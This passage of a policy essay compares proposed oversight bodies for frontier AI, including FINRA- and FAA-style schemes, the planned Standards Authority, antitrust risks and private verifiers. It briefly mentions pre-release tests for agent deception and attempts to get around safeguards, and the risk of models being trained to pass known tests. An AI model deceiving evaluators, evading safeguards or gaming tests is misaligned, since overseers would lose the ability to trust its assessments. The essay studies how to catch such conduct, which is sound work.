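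That programme failed even though a public agency ran it, so government involvement is not enough if firms can leave. A body for AI that covered only the most capable models would have a gap in coverage, which can matter just as much.

### The attempt to copy FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American "Standards Body" on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants it to resemble FINRA, with federal oversight, funding mostly from industry, and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would work in stages:

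1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Once the review has proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass it before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and, for agents, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update them perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

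Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration about a month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, and that an American-led body should be able to limit access to the most dangerous ones. Like other rules on testing before release, such a scheme would not have covered OpenAI's July tests. FINRA's inspectors, in contrast, examine how a firm supervises its own staff and systems, regardless of what it is about to sell.

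Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) says the plan was partly a response to companies' complaints about the government's improvised restrictions in June. The plan left open what the body would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The last question is hard because the SEC's expertise is in protecting investors and markets.

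In August officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it soon stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had raised objections in a telephone call with President Trump in the week of 17 August. He argued that the organisation's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). His argument about appointees makes sense, since the people who run such a body can matter more than its legal powers. In early September two models for the organisation were still under consideration, and industry would have run both, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two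 AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

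The companies had first wanted federal oversight. When the executive order stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which gives the fullest public account of the plan. The authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
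- work out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary commitments
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but several members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test them all. The group also had not decided who could join. It expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first assessments, though the standards might cover their models later if they became capable enough. The group was considering former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for the leadership and METR founder Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser, among others, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list.

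| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms have to take part? | Yes, to trade with the public | Not at first; later, to deploy a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Which public body supervises it? | SEC | A federal body, not named | None |
| What can it do to a firm that breaks a rule? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Eventually keep its model off the US market | Companies have not said |

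The third column describes a voluntary body. Stan (2026) confirms in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. It could still be useful. For instance, if all three founders reported incidents in the same format, an insurer or a legislature could compare them. Congress could also give the authority legal powers later, much as it required brokers to join an existing association.

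However, the signatories of the Joint Commitment have to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, probably before the authority that would certify those auditors exists.

### Who controls the body

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, argues that only a supervised body with compulsory membership can end the race between developers. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for its new models because it saw little sense in being the only developer to keep one while competitors pushed ahead. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would become the self-regulatory organisation. If a model scored above a danger threshold, its developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. If the forum failed to act against a developer that skipped this step, the agency could go to court itself.

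Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. With a dozen AI companies, the same rule would require at least 13 independent directors who understand frontier AI and don't work for any of the companies. Few people qualify, and many of those who do have worked for one of the companies or hope to.

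The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials from NIST and the National Security Agency, accepts the FINRA model but raises concerns about funding. Before 2008, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings proved far too generous. The article therefore proposes separating three jobs: defining what "safe" means, building shared testing tools, and doing the evaluations. Under this proposal, AI companies could pay for the tools, but none of their money should fund the work of defining "safe".

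Thomas wants industry money because it lets the body pay market salaries. The two positions are closer than they look, because a mandatory fee set by law gives a company much less influence than a donation does. If the founders of the Standards Authority fund it voluntarily, any of them can threaten to stop paying.

The Council on Foreign Relations article also raises a security problem that FINRA never had. A body that sees every developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be military secrets. The body would need strong security, which costs money and makes it harder to publish results. It would also need a legal right of access, since companies now decide for each release what an evaluator may see.

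Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, is more worried about control by the president. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Gadinis writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Gadinis says the Treasury's planned body would report to a Treasury official, whereas the July report said it would report to the SEC. By Gadinis's argument, which one it reports to would make little difference, because the president can dismiss the heads of both.

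Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes a written standard from an independent board and a profession of auditors to check that developers follow it. Companies already have internal procedures that these auditors could check. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. The proposal is modelled on accounting, where the profession founded an international standards committee in 1973 and controlled it until the SEC refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

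OpenAI supports Appia, a related project that OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as an effort to turn international standards into specific criteria that outside assessors can check.

Accounting also provides the main evidence against relying on standards and auditors alone. Enron, an American energy company, had to follow detailed accounting standards, and Arthur Andersen audited its books. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Accounting firms reviewed the quality of one another's work, and Andersen had been passing those reviews. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress replaced these peer reviews with inspections by a public board, whose members the SEC appoints. So Gadinis's plan can keep the president out of writing the standard, but someone with legal powers probably still has to inspect the auditors.

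### The charge that incumbents would shut out competitors

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. According to 李, some people close to the industry have the same worry about the Standards Authority, particularly on behalf of open-source developers.

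Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of compliance would keep out hardly anyone. This is a good answer for audits and paperwork, but a rule can also exclude competitors by requiring something they can't do. If a standard required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, Google could comply at almost no cost, but developers that publish their models' weights could not comply at all. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, so the motive behind it is hard to judge.

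In 1980, for example, a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model building code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust claim stand. Public comment and government approval, which the planned Standards Authority would lack, make such tactics harder because they let an excluded company appeal to someone who is not its competitor.

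### Antitrust limits on joint safety rules

American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Claiming that such an agreement protects safety is a weak defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because competitors may not decide under the law that competition is harmful.

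The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do:

| Agreement between developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| To publish a common test that anyone may use | Low |
| To accept audits only from auditors they have certified | Moderate, if the criteria exclude people without good reason |
| To delay or slow the development of new models | High, because it limits what customers can buy |

On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers claim that these public statements amount to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

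To win, the subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something. Executives can say similar things in public without having an agreement. But The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking before Amodei's call, and the subscribers' lawyers will presumably want to know what they said. Talks about a testing standard would not prove an agreement to slow down. The lawsuit may still discourage useful cooperation, since companies have to pay lawyers even if they win.

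Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, the Associated Press reported. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its work faces single rather than triple damages. The law does not cover the companies that take part in the organisation, so the founders of the Standards Authority would remain exposed to triple damages.

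Supervision by a public agency can better protect industry bodies from antitrust law. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions until 1975, which would have been price-fixing in most industries. The Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) that antitrust law did not apply, because Congress had given the SEC power over the commissions and the SEC had used it. An AI body with a supervisor like the SEC could probably coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests, without breaking antitrust law. The case also shows the risk of such an exemption, since customers paid fixed commissions for decades under SEC supervision. An exemption limited to testing, incident reports and security would carry less of this risk than one that also covered release dates.

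### Licensed private verifiers

A government can also license competing private companies to oversee AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the required results, such as a maximum accident rate. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice, which decides how to achieve those results. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the required results.

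Developers have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator's licence is worth $20 million in future profits, and rejecting a doubtful model would lose it a client worth $3 million. If the regulator considers only money, it will reject the model only when approval carries more than a 15% chance of losing the licence. If one bad approval in fifty leads to an accident that exposes the regulator, the chance is 2%, so it will approve the model.

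Thomas objects that the government would have to run its own tests to find out whether the private regulators' results are valid, duplicating their work, but it would need to repeat only some of it. In this example, if the government rechecked 14% of approvals at random and always recognised a bad one, the chance of exposure would rise to almost 16%, which is enough. A larger client, or a test that misses some bad models, would require more checking.

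An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports random checks. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier for a second auditor to re-measure than an agent's behaviour. Still, the Joint Commitment lets each company choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did.

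California has adopted a version of this model. In April 2026, Thomas described SB 813 as a pending bill under which a state commission would license "independent verification organizations", whose approval could help an AI company defend itself in court. Companies could choose whether to take part. The bill became law that September, but the state has until January 2028 to designate the organisations.

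Thomas criticised the April version for giving AI companies no direct part in setting the standards, which would leave the state short of knowledge, and for being voluntary. Giving companies no direct part also makes it harder for them to write themselves easy rules. The voluntary design is the more serious problem because the least careful developer has the least reason to take part. Protecting companies from lawsuits would attract more of them, but it would also weaken their fear of liability. That protection is worth offering only if the verifiers prevent more harm than the fear would have.

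In a variant called private governance, developers join competing private bodies and receive legal protection as long as the government certifies their body. If a body loses its certificate because one member was careless, every member loses the protection, so members have a reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators do. Thomas would require each body to have a minimum number of members, because this pressure is weak when there are only a few.

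### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, Amodei's chosen model, relies heavily on the companies it regulates. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. In early October 2018 Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more.

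On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Some FAA test staff knew of the change, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, and the FAA had left approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's employees. Similarly, an AI agent that gains a new tool after its assessment can do things the assessment did not cover.

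Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this test, but no one told the FAA. Rules that rely on a person to approve or stop an agent's actions depend on a similar assumption, which has to be tested.

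Money and pressure help explain the silence. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as unimportant. Boeing later admitted that two of its own pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on training. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

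The FAA made serious mistakes of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not corrected. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf and assigns them FAA advisers. Managers who interfere with these employees' work face penalties. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the review of a new critical feature.

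These changes deal with information and pressure, but Boeing still pays the people who do the checking. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that managers could still retaliate against these people, for example through their pay. Thomas's plan to lend developers' staff to the committees that write audit rules would need to protect those staff from similar retaliation. A FINRA-style body would at least employ its own inspectors, so a company could not cut their pay.

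In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the final inspection of each new 737 MAX before delivery. It let Boeing resume some of this work in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks.
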